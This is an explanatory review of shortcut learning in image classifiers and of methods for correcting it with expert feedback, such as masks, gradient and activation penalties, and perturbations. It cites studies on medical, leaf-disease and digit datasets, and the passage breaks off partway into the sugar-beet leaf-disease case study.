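# Correcting shortcut learning in image classifiers with human feedback: methods, teachers and their reliability

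## How shortcuts arise and how a teacher can correct them

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of several classes, such as healthy or cancerous tissue. Developers collect images, label each with the right class, and train a neural network by adjusting its weights until its answers match the labels. The network may come to match them for a reason the developers never intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could predict it reasonably well while having learned little about the disease.

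A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the training data because of a spurious feature and fails where that feature no longer accompanies the class. A *spurious feature*, which many papers call a confounder, correlates with the class in the data but does not determine it. The *causal feature* is the one that does determine the class, according to domain knowledge. Some papers call a shortcut a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions but was responding to the faces of the people asking. To correct a shortcut with human feedback, a person who knows the causal feature looks at how the classifier decides and says what is wrong, and developers train the network to follow that correction.

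### Why training produces shortcuts

Spurious correlations have two origins, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). Some exist in the world: waterbirds appear over water more often than landbirds do. Others come from how the images were gathered, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Which correlations count as spurious depends on the task. For someone sorting birds by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's appearance is spurious. The network receives only images and labels, which are not enough to determine which features are relevant.

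Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation, looks for the weights $\theta$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training images:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for a poor answer on image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. Every image counts equally, so a rule that fits 98 images in 100 brings the average penalty most of the way down, whatever the rule depends on. Geirhos and colleagues add that the usual loss function, cross-entropy, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. In the training images of their toy example, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new images that followed this pattern, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. Classifying by shape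 or by the number of white pixels would have worked just as well on the training data.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) examines why networks so often rely on a spurious feature when a valid one is also present. It separates two properties of a feature: its predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and its availability (how easily a network can extract it). The experiments used artificial data with two features, one that predicted the class correctly 90% of the time and another that was less predictive but had a larger amplitude in the input. When the advantage in availability was big enough, networks relied more on the less predictive feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and slight in linear models. In images, a difference in size alone could produce it. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, relied on the colour of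 a large object over that of a small one even when the large object was less predictive of the label. This may be why classifiers so often rely on backgrounds rather than the objects in front of them.

The two properties may also reinforce each other. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation to the true label. Collecting more images does not reliably help either, because large and varied datasets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts, as Geirhos and colleagues point out.

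### Four groups of images

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 images in two classes, A and B, and the background is a spurious feature. In each class, 98% of the images have the background typical of that class. A *group label* gives both an image's class and whether the spurious feature is present, so there are four groups. The table compares two imaginary classifiers. The first uses only the background. The second uses the causal feature and misclassifies one in ten images in every group.

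| Group | Images | Correct, background only | Correct, causal feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, background typical of A | 490 | 490 | 441 |
| Class A, background typical of B | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Class B, background typical of A | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Class B, background typical of B | 490 | 490 | 441 |
| Overall accuracy | | 98% | 90% |
| Average group accuracy | | 50% | 90% |
| Worst group accuracy | | 0% | 90% |

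*Average group accuracy* is the mean of the accuracies for each group. For the classifier that uses the background, it is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50%. *Worst group accuracy* is the lowest of the four accuracies. Anyone who compares these two classifiers by overall accuracy will pick the one that uses the shortcut.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained real networks on data with exactly these proportions. In their simplest dataset, Squares, each image shows a small square on a plain background. The square's brightness determines the class, and the background's brightness only correlates with it. They used 800 images for training and 200 for validation (choosing among versions of the network). The trained ResNet-18 scored 97.5% on the validation images, with an average group accuracy of 49.7% and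 a worst group accuracy of 0%. These figures are consistent with a network that misclassified all four exceptional images and one ordinary image. On a separate test set with 400 images per group, its average group accuracy was 51.1%.

The validation score did not reveal the shortcut because developers usually split one collection at random, so both parts contain the same correlation. Training accuracy did not reveal it either, because the network had memorised the eight exceptions in each small group and classified every training image correctly.

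Group labels on the validation images are of limited help when the groups are this small, because with two images in a group, a single changed answer moves the average group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. On tissue images from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour, Delzer and Bender measured an average group accuracy of 75.0% in validation and 55.3% on the large test set.

The proportions alone do not determine how much a shortcut harms accuracy. Delzer and Bender also trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the spurious feature and the same 490/10/10/490 split. It reached 72.7% average group accuracy on the test images, far above the result on Squares. They attribute the difference to complexity, since a network has to combine many cues to infer gender but can detect background brightness easily.

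### Correction with group labels

Two methods that use no explanations and no teacher serve as standard baselines. Both need group labels.

Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) changes what training minimises. Where standard training minimises the average loss over all images, Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

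where $L_g$ is the average loss over the training images of group $g$. In practice the algorithm raises the weight of groups with high loss as training goes on. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this does little by itself in a large network, because such a network can memorise all its training images, and then no group has any loss left to reduce. On the task of telling blond from dark hair, standard training and Group DRO both ended with 41.1% worst group accuracy. Once they added a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents memorising, Group DRO rose to 86.7% and standard training fell to 37.8%. The price is a group label for every training image.

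Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is based on an experiment in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). The experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water scenes. A network trained on images that paired bird and background as expected 95% of the time had 73.8% accuracy in its worst group, but 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. The network had learned what the birds look like, but its last layer, which combines the extracted features, gave the background too much weight. DFR therefore keeps the rest of the network and trains a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. In the paper's benchmark, this raised worst group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% listed for Group DRO.

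This observation does not always hold. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and they got better results by using features from all layers. A more practical problem is that the smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. Delzer and Bender had eight images per group, 32 in all, and DFR raised the average group accuracy on Squares only from 51.1% to 52.1%, while Group DRO reached 61.3%. The trial put DFR at a disadvantage because the 32 images came from the student's own training data, and Kirichenko and colleagues had found that held-out images work considerably better. Still, a hospital with few images would face the same choice.

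### The correction loop

Group labels presuppose that somebody has already worked out what the spurious feature is. Feedback methods can start before that point. The classifier under correction is the *student*, and whoever or whatever supplies the feedback is the *teacher*. The loop has four steps:

1. A program produces an explanation of the student's decisions in a form that the teacher can inspect.
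2. The teacher compares the explanation with what determines the class and responds.
3. The developers turn the response into a training signal.
4. They retrain the student, test it, and go round again if the shortcut persists.

*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to EluciDebug, a program that sorted email. It showed users which words counted towards "work" or "personal" and let them raise or lower a word's weight. An image network has millions of weights and usually no single one that stands for "watermark", so the third step is less direct. Teso and colleagues describe several ways to make the correction. Developers can add or relabel training data, or add a term to the loss that penalises the student for using what the teacher rejected. Some methods edit the model's parameters or rules directly.

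The fourth step has the same validation problem. A rise in overall accuracy on images from the same collection doesn't show whether the model still uses the shortcut, and may even be a bad sign. A sound test needs images in which the spurious feature appears without the class and the class without the feature, with enough images in each group for a reliable result.

For the first step, the most common explanation is a *heatmap*, which scores each pixel by its contribution to the classifier's output and displays the scores as colours over the image. Delzer and Bender used heatmaps on a network that separates smiling from unsmiling faces, after adding a watermark to every photograph and making it bolder on most of the smiling ones. The heatmaps highlighted the watermark, and on some faces the mouth contributed almost nothing. A heatmap shows *where* in the image the evidence was, but is much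 less informative about *what* it was. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that a heatmap can miss a dependence on size, position or overall colour, and cannot highlight something that is absent.

A *counterfactual* is a realistic, slightly altered version of an image that changes the classifier's prediction. For an unsmiling face, a program searches for a small change that makes the network predict "smiling". If the altered face now smiles, the network has used the causal feature, at least on this image. If the mouth is the same but the watermark is bolder, the image is a *false counterfactual*, meaning that the prediction changed without a change in the causal feature. The teacher can see this by comparing the two pictures, without a map of pixels. Keeping the altered image realistic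 is difficult. Tiny patterns of noise can also change the prediction, but they don't show the teacher which features the network uses.

### Kinds of feedback and kinds of teacher

A teacher can give feedback in several forms. The most literal is a *mask*, which marks the parts of an image that are relevant to the class and the parts that are not. The teacher has to draw masks image by image, and they suit a watermark in a corner far better than a classifier that judges ovarian follicles by their size, where the misleading evidence and the real evidence occupy the same pixels. To save labour, software can sort thousands of heatmaps into clusters, and the teacher labels a whole cluster as sound or as a shortcut. Other methods present concepts, such as a colour or an object part, for the teacher to reject. With counterfactuals, the teacher judges whether the class really changed in each altered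 image. A teacher can also write a sentence that describes the mistake. One sentence may cover an entire dataset, but another system then has to work out which images and features it refers to.

The obvious teacher is an expert, who knows the causal feature but has little time. Laypeople are easier to find and can judge birds or smiles, but can hardly judge tissue samples. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, can apply an expert's written description to far more images than the expert could view, such as knee radiographs that carry hospital tags. A program can also act as the teacher by using a stored mask to check whether a counterfactual altered the pixels that matter. Many experiments use an *oracle teacher*, a model that stands in for a person and is trained on data without the spurious correlation.

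Bender and colleagues compared several of these teachers on Squares. Verdicts from a human, an oracle and a mask all improved the student, and the oracle's improved it most. Random verdicts reduced its accuracy to chance, so the gain came from what the teachers knew, not from the extra images alone. A careless teacher can therefore leave a classifier worse than before. Testing with an oracle hides this risk, because a method's success with one doesn't show how often a person would answer correctly. Oracles are convenient because they answer thousands of questions consistently, but training one requires the data whose absence caused the problem.

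## Marking the image regions to ignore

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) uses a teacher's mask of irrelevant pixels directly in the training loss. The method measures how strongly the student's output depends on each marked pixel and penalises that dependence. In most later work on masks, researchers either change the measurement or dispute that it captures what matters.

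The measurement is the *input gradient*. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, and a heatmap can display these rates directly. They are quick to compute, which matters because training needs a new explanation of every image each time the weights change. On a laptop, Ross and colleagues computed the gradients for one small image in about 45 millionths of a second. LIME, a popular explanation method that hides parts of an image and records how the prediction changes, took about a second and a half.

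### The right-reasons loss

Take $N$ training images with $D$ pixels each, and $K$ classes. The student gives image $n$ a probability $\hat{y}_{nk}$ of belonging to class $k$, and the label $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The teacher's mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 where pixel $d$ of image $n$ is irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The loss has three terms:

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{weight decay}}$$

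The first term is cross-entropy, the ordinary penalty for giving the right class a low probability. The second takes the gradient at every pixel and multiplies it by the mask, so that only marked pixels count. Squaring penalizes a pixel equally whether it raises or lowers the output. The third term, weight decay, discourages large weights, which tends to make the student's output vary more smoothly. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the second and third terms.

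The loss penalizes large gradients in irrelevant regions but does not reward them in relevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose this because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, and it may rightly be small when the student classifies an image with confidence. They also kept the marked pixels instead of deleting them, since a human mask may be imprecise.

An image without a mask adds nothing to the second term, so the teacher doesn't have to mark every image. In one test, images of 5 by 5 pixels could be classified by either of two rules, and the network always learned the one about the corners. To switch it to the other rule, the experimenters had to mark the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When they included marked images in every training batch, 50 marked images were enough.

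### A worked example

A simple example is a classifier with two classes and two inputs, a causal feature $x_1$ and a watermark $x_2$. It computes a score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and gives class 1 the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. A training image of class 1 has the input (1, 1).

A model with weights (0.5, 3) gives this image the score 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. A model with weights (3.5, 0) also gives it 3.5. Both therefore assign the right class a probability of 0.971, and the label loss cannot separate them. The teacher now marks the second input as irrelevant. With two classes, the gradient in the second term of the loss works out as

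$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_2}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-2p)\,w_2$$

For the first model this is (1 − 1.941) × 3 = −2.82, and its square is about 8.0. For the second model it is 0, because the weight on the watermark is 0.

| | Weights (0.5, 3) | Weights (3.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the input (1, 1) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Weight decay, $\lambda_2$ = 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0012 |
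| Penalty on the second input, $\lambda_1$ = 1 | 7.98 | 0 |
| Total loss | 8.01 | 0.031 |
| Score for the input (1, −1) | −2.5 | 3.5 |

Without the penalty, weight decay would slightly favour the model that relies on the watermark, because its weights are smaller overall. That model switches to the wrong class when the watermark changes but the causal feature stays the same (last row).

Summing over both classes keeps the penalty large when the model is confident. If a model is already 97% confident in the right class, the gradient of that class's log probability alone would give a penalty of only 0.008, because the model can hardly become more confident. In practice, Ross and colleagues found the two versions comparable, with the sum slightly more stable.

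The formula also fails to penalize a model that predicts $p$ = 0.5, because the factor $(1-2p)$ is then zero. If $\lambda_1$ is too large, training can reduce the second term at the expense of the first, producing a model that does no better than guessing. Since validation accuracy does not reveal a shortcut, Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal in size. In their tests, missing this balance by a factor of ten made little difference.

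### Decoy MNIST

The best-known test of the method uses Decoy MNIST, which Ross and colleagues made from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They added a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's brightness was 255 − 25 × the digit, so it ranged from white for a 0 to nearly black for a 9. In the test images, the brightness was random.

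On ordinary MNIST, their small network scored 98% in training and 96% in testing. On Decoy MNIST, it scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing. Once they marked the squares as irrelevant and trained with the penalty, test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary MNIST.

This first demonstration was convincing, but the task was easy. The square never overlaps the digit, and the experimenters had placed it themselves, so nobody had to inspect a heatmap or draw a mask. When Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) repeated the test in *Interpretations are Useful*, training on labels alone gave 60.1% accuracy, and three explanation penalties gave between 97.2% and 99.0%, so the benchmark can no longer help anyone choose between them.

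The 2017 paper also describes a procedure for teachers who do not know what to mark. A program trains one network, marks the pixels with the largest gradients, and trains a second network that must avoid them. It can repeat this several times, and an expert then picks the network whose explanations make sense. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy reached on ordinary digits. But by the last round some networks were using the squares again, so the expert's inspection is necessary.

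### Penalising a region's contribution

Training adjusts weights by following the gradient of the loss, so adding a gradient penalty to the loss means computing the gradient of a gradient. Rieger and colleagues point out that this is slow and more than doubles the memory required. They also wanted to penalise features that consist of many pixels acting together, which gradients for individual pixels describe poorly.

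Their replacement, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), divides the student's score for an image into a sum of two parts. The part $\beta$ comes from the marked region, including the interactions among its pixels, and $\gamma$ contains everything else. The program carries this division through the network layer by layer while it computes the prediction. The penalty is the distance between $\beta$ and the value the teacher wants, which is zero for a region the student should ignore. CDEP doesn't require a second gradient, and developers can freeze the early layers of a large network and correct only the last ones.

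Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant photographs of skin lesions from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). About half the benign images contained a colourful patch, like a sticking plaster, beside the lesion, and none of the malignant ones did. A network trained on labels alone learned to treat the patch as a sign that the lesion was benign. The table gives results on test images without patches. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, and F1 combines the share of malignant lesions found with the share of malignant predictions that were correct.

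| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, all images | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Labels only, images with patches left out | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 |

CDEP performed best, but discarding the patched images (second row) achieved more than half of its improvement without any explanation method. The gradient penalty's poor result is hard to interpret because memory limits forced the experimenters to train it with small batches and a low learning rate, and they could not search widely for better settings.

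Marking regions cannot correct the shortcut in ColorMNIST, where every digit has its own colour in training and the colours are inverted in the test images. The colour covers exactly the pixels that form the digit, so no mask can separate the two. Rieger and colleagues instead penalised the contribution of single pixels, reasoning that one pixel carries colour but no shape. This raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, whereas accuracy stayed at 0.2% with the gradient penalty. Random guessing would give 10%, so the method helped, but the classifier was still poor.

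### Penalising a pixel's influence on training

The input gradient describes a finished network, but Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, wanted the penalty to reflect how training produced that network. They used influence functions, a statistical tool that estimates how a fitted model would change if one training example changed slightly. Applied to pixels, it estimates how much a small change to a training image would alter the network's weights. The full calculation requires inverting a very large matrix, so they left that matrix out. They multiplied what remained by the input gradient and penalised the square of the product in the marked region. A marked pixel is therefore penalised when it affects both the prediction and what the network learns.

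They tried this on photographs of horses and dogs in which a source tag in the corner often revealed the class. To find out what the corrected networks used, they scrambled only the region marked as irrelevant in one set of test images, which should not matter to a sound classifier, and everything else in another set, which should ruin its accuracy.

| Training | Tag region scrambled | Everything else scrambled |
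|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71% | 74% |
| Gradient penalty | 81% | 65% |
| Influence penalty | 84% | 76% |

Shao and colleagues interpret these results as a success for the influence penalty, which did best when the tag was unreadable. By their own criterion, however, accuracy with the animal scrambled and the tag region intact (the last column) should have fallen. It rose from 74% to 76% with the influence penalty, and only the gradient penalty reduced it. On a second dataset, of diseased and healthy leaves, the influence penalty improved both measures. Accuracy rose from 50% to 62% with the background scrambled and fell from 70% to 51% with the leaf scrambled. Shao and colleagues simulated the feedback and left testing with people to future work.

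### Penalising activity inside the network

Both kinds of gradient-based penalty act on the input pixels, but a modern image network has many layers after the input. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, placed text tags in the corners of chest X-rays and trained networks with masks marking the tags. With either the gradient penalty or the influence penalty, the tags could reappear as strong activations (intermediate outputs) in the deeper layers.

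Their remedy relies on a property of convolutional networks, the standard type for images: each layer's output keeps the spatial layout of the picture. A tag in the top left corner of the X-ray produces activity in the top left of each layer's map. The method widens the teacher's mask by a pixel in each direction, shrinks it to the size of each layer's map, and penalises all activity underneath:

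$$L_{\text{TAP}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big\lVert M^{(l)} \odot A^{(l)}\big\rVert_1$$

Here $A^{(l)}$ is the activation map of layer $l$, $M^{(l)}$ is the resized mask, $\odot$ multiplies them position by position, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute values. The network computes its activations anyway, so the penalty adds little computation. A ResNet-18 processed 36.7 batches a second with this penalty and 38.5 without it, compared with 12.5 with the gradient penalty and 7.3 with the influence penalty.

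Zhang and colleagues wrote "ABC" on normal chest X-rays and "XYZ" on those with pneumonia, then swapped the tags in the test. They did the same on knee X-rays, with one tag for each of five grades of osteoarthritis. The activation penalty made all three of the larger networks they tried largely insensitive to the swap. On the chest images, the influence penalty failed with one of these networks and the gradient penalty failed with another. On the knee images, both left the student networks dependent on the tags. The results look better than a hospital could expect because the experimenters chose the strength of each penalty on validation images with altered tags, which requires already knowing the shortcut and being able to edit it.

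### Where the masks come from

All these methods assume that the masks already exist. For the skin lesions, Rieger and colleagues made them with a program that divided each photograph into segments of similar colour and marked those that differed substantially from typical Caucasian skin. This works because the patches are brightly coloured. On darker skin, the same rule might well mark the skin itself. Such rules are also possible only for spurious features that are easy to describe in terms of pixels.

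Zhang and colleagues replaced the human teacher with a second network, trained on a small set of images without tags that they had set aside (10% or 1% of the training images). The teacher then produced a heatmap for each tagged image, and a program marked the lowest-scoring pixels as areas to ignore. Since the teacher could not have learned the tags, they should mostly fall in those areas.

For the chest X-rays, this worked even with the 1% teacher, which was trained on about fifty images. That teacher was a weak classifier, with an F1 of 0.668, but its students were notably better and mostly ignored the tags. Evidently, a teacher can identify the regions to ignore without being good at the diagnosis. For the knees, however, only one of three student networks kept a good accuracy, and it remained somewhat sensitive to the tags. Another failed to train well, and the third went back to the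 shortcut. The method also needs clean images, and someone has to make sure that they contain no tags. Alternatively, a vision-language model can produce masks from a written description.

Radiologists could supply masks without drawing anything, because an eye tracker can record where they look while they read images as usual. Software can turn the recording into a map by placing a blurred spot wherever the eyes rested and making it brighter the longer they stayed. Regions brighter than some threshold count as relevant, and the rest becomes the area to ignore. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Eye-gaze-guided Vision Transformer for Rectifying Shortcut Learning*, proposed using gaze to guide a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into small squares and learns which squares to combine.

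Gaze is a less reliable guide to relevance than a drawn mask, however. A radiologist may study a shadow for several seconds to rule it out, or read a hospital tag to tell left from right. Both would be bright on the gaze map, though neither is evidence for the diagnosis. The map can also give relevant regions too little weight, because an experienced reader can judge a clear region at a glance. Some spurious features also lie where the expert has to look. A drain that doctors have already inserted to treat a collapsed lung sits next to the signs of the disease, so a gaze map would mark both as relevant, whereas someone drawing a mask by hand can leave the drain out.

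### A flat spot does not mean an unused feature

In the worked example, a zero gradient proved that the model ignored the watermark, because a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere. A neural network's gradient can vary between inputs. The squares in Decoy MNIST take only ten shades in the training images, so a network's output could be flat around each of those shades and change only between them. The gradient and the penalty would then be zero at every training image, even though the shade completely determined the prediction.

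Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, showed that this is a practical problem. They trained a small network on points in a plane, where the horizontal position was the causal feature and the vertical position was the one to ignore. With the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes ran vertically at every training point, as it should, but curved in the gaps between them. Only strong weight decay straightened it. They also proved, for a simpler family of statistical models, that even if the slope is exactly zero at every training point, the output can still change in proportion to a change in the irrelevant input, unless the function is very smooth. However, a network too smooth to react sharply to any input may also miss the causal feature.

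Their alternative is to change the marked pixels during training and require the right answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big[\ell(x_n, y_n;\theta) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell(x_n + \epsilon\odot m_n,\, y_n;\theta)\Big]$$

The mask $m_n$ confines the change $\epsilon$ to the irrelevant region, and $\kappa$ limits how far any pixel may move. Taking the maximum trains the network against the most harmful change within these limits. One version searches for that change in seven small steps. Another computes a range that is certain to contain every possible output, but it works only for small networks. Ross and colleagues decided against perturbations in 2017 because someone would have to define sensible changes for each kind of data. Heo and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using a mask and a limit on the size of the change.

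Perturbations have their own weakness when the irrelevant region is large, because there are too many possible changes to cover. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model trained on randomly perturbed inputs. If 90 irrelevant inputs each predict the answer exactly and one relevant input predicts it with a noise variance of 0.1, the model gives the relevant input a weight of only 0.1 and the irrelevant ones a combined weight of 0.9. Heo and colleagues therefore also tried both penalties at once.

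Every method solved the original Decoy MNIST, so the researchers built a harder version in which the decoy fills half the image and swaps sides with the digit at random. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The perturbation rows give results for the step-by-step search. For the leaves, the worst group is the class with the lower accuracy when the background is replaced by a constant colour. For the skin lesions, the groups are defined by both class and patch.

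| Training | Harder Decoy MNIST, average | Leaves, worst group | Skin lesions, worst group | Skin lesions, cancerous images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 15.1 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 79.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 63.2 |
| CDEP | 14.5 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 62.2 |
| Perturbations | 67.6 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 71.7 |
| Perturbations and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 70.4 |

The combination works because the two penalties have different weaknesses. On the harder digits, the gradient penalty made the network insensitive to the decoy but also weakened its response to the digit. The range-based version of the perturbations, which scored about the same as the search, preserved the response to the digit but left some sensitivity to the decoy. Training with the combined penalty took seven times as long as training on labels alone.

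CDEP does much worse in Heo and colleagues' tests than in those by Rieger and colleagues. The two groups used different networks, different measures and, for the digits, different data. Heo and colleagues also trained CDEP without the pretrained network used in the original paper, so their results don't establish which penalty is better in general.

The last column is the most troubling for a doctor because every correction lowered accuracy on the cancerous images, in two cases by more than 16 percentage points, although the results varied a good deal over only three runs. The shortcut had probably been helping with these images. No cancerous lesion has a patch, so a network that treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer catches more cancers but also raises many false alarms. A correction can therefore raise worst-group accuracy and still lead to more missed cancers. Whether that is an improvement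 depends on how harmful missed cancers are compared with false alarms.

Perturbations do not guarantee that the network ignores the patch either. When Heo and colleagues painted over the patches in benign images with the average colour, accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with the search, and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the one trained with the guaranteed range. The painted area may look odd to a network, but drops of 37 and 17 points suggest that the patch still mattered.

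### Forbidding the wrong reason

Even a penalty that works perfectly rules out only one feature. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that a network barred from using one wrong reason may switch to another, and that pointing to the right evidence is easier than listing every possible mistake. They also point out that the label loss and the explanation penalty can pull the weights in opposite directions, so that the two cancel out and the network learns slowly or settles on a poor compromise.

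Their method alternates between two steps, one for each goal. The first step trains the whole network on the labels. The second runs the image through the network's early layers twice, once complete and once with everything outside the expert's region blanked out. It then adjusts a single added layer so that the features of the complete image resemble those of the partly blanked one.

In one test they trained networks to tell simple drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, from cats, which have round ones. They then tested the networks on plain triangles and circles, which only a network that had learned the head shape could classify. After training on 100 class-balanced images, the average accuracy over 30 networks was 62.3% with labels only, 60.6% with the gradient penalty and 81.3% with the alternating method. But with 1,000 images, nine in ten of them from one class, the three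 results were within about one percentage point of each other.

These comparisons mainly concern learning from very few images, so they are weaker evidence about the case the gradient penalty was designed for, where a known spurious feature appears in a known place. For that case, Tao and Shokri suggest removing the feature from the data and training on what is left. The skin-lesion results partly support this suggestion, since leaving out the patched images worked nearly as well as CDEP. This is harder when nearly every image of a class has the feature, because too little data would remain to train on.

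### A better heatmap is not yet a better classifier

A classifier may not do better at other hospitals just because its heatmaps look right after correction. For example, the first heatmap might highlight a hospital tag, and after a teacher marks the tag and the classifier is retrained, the heatmap might highlight the lung. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) began by assuming that such a change meant better generalization, but found evidence against it.

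They compared several ways of training with masks, including the right-reasons loss. An expert outlines the relevant region in each mask, and the network should ignore everything outside it. For each trained network, they recorded the AUC on test images in which the spurious correlation had changed. They also took the pixels with the highest heatmap scores, as many as the mask contained, and measured their overlap with the expert's region. If good heatmaps indicate good generalisation, AUC and overlap should rise together.

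In an experiment on artificial images, the task was to tell one cross from two. A small box in a bottom corner indicated the answer in the 500 training images, but in the test images the box was in the opposite corner. A network trained on labels alone had an AUC of 0, meaning that it ranked every pair of images in the wrong order. The mask-based penalties moved the heatmaps away from the box and improved the AUC, although training with the right-reasons loss was unstable and never reached the best performance.

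In a control experiment, Viviano and colleagues trained a network on images in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the expert's region, so that the box was never recognisable. The network classified intact test images well, but its heatmaps still highlighted the box, so a teacher who judged by the heatmaps would have rejected a classifier that worked.

Viviano and colleagues then built two tasks from public medical images, one in which the disease correlated with the hospital and one in which it correlated with the angle of the picture. Training with masks still improved accuracy when these correlations changed. But the networks whose heatmaps best matched the experts' masks did not reliably generalise best. The researchers suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular region of the image. A different scanner, for example, can change the contrast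 of the whole picture, including the lungs.

Different heatmap techniques often disagree about the same network, so the result could have depended on the technique. Viviano and colleagues anticipated this and computed their heatmaps in three ways, one of which blanked out parts of the image instead of using gradients. The masks did help as a training signal, but the finding undermines the use of heatmaps to confirm that the correction worked. Confirming that still requires test images that break the spurious correlation.

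## Plant scientists correct a classifier of leaf disease

Cercospora leaf spot is the most destructive leaf disease of sugar beet. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a network could recognise it. The researchers sprayed plants with spores of the fungus that causes the disease, then cut discs 2 cm across from infected and healthy leaves and laid them on agar, a nutrient jelly. They photographed the discs on five consecutive days, which gave 504 images of healthy tissue and 1,906 of infected tissue. Only about half the infected samples had visible spots.

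The hyperspectral camera recorded brightness in narrow bands from 380 to 1,010 nanometres, which includes some infrared light. An ordinary photograph stores only three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached a balanced accuracy of 99%, and a second network, which received only the red, green and blue bands, reached 89%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, so labelling every image "infected" would score 50%, although it would be correct for 79% of the images.

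A score of 99% looked suspicious for such a difficult task, so the researchers computed heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which shows which areas of a network's last convolutional layer contributed to the prediction. For healthy discs, the heatmaps covered much of the leaf. For infected discs, they highlighted the agar around the leaf, even when the spots were clearly visible. Measurements confirmed that the agar around infected discs reflected light differently from the agar around healthy ones. The network had learned a real correlation, but it is useless in a field, where leaves don't lie on agar.

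### One judgement, applied to every image

A plant physiologist looked at the predictions and heatmaps and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers therefore made a mask for each image that marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant. They then retrained the network from its initial weights, applying the right-reasons loss to the gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels.

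The physiologist ruled out the agar but did not say what the network should look for on the leaf. This was the safer instruction, because even an expert can't be certain which part of a leaf shows the infection before spots appear.

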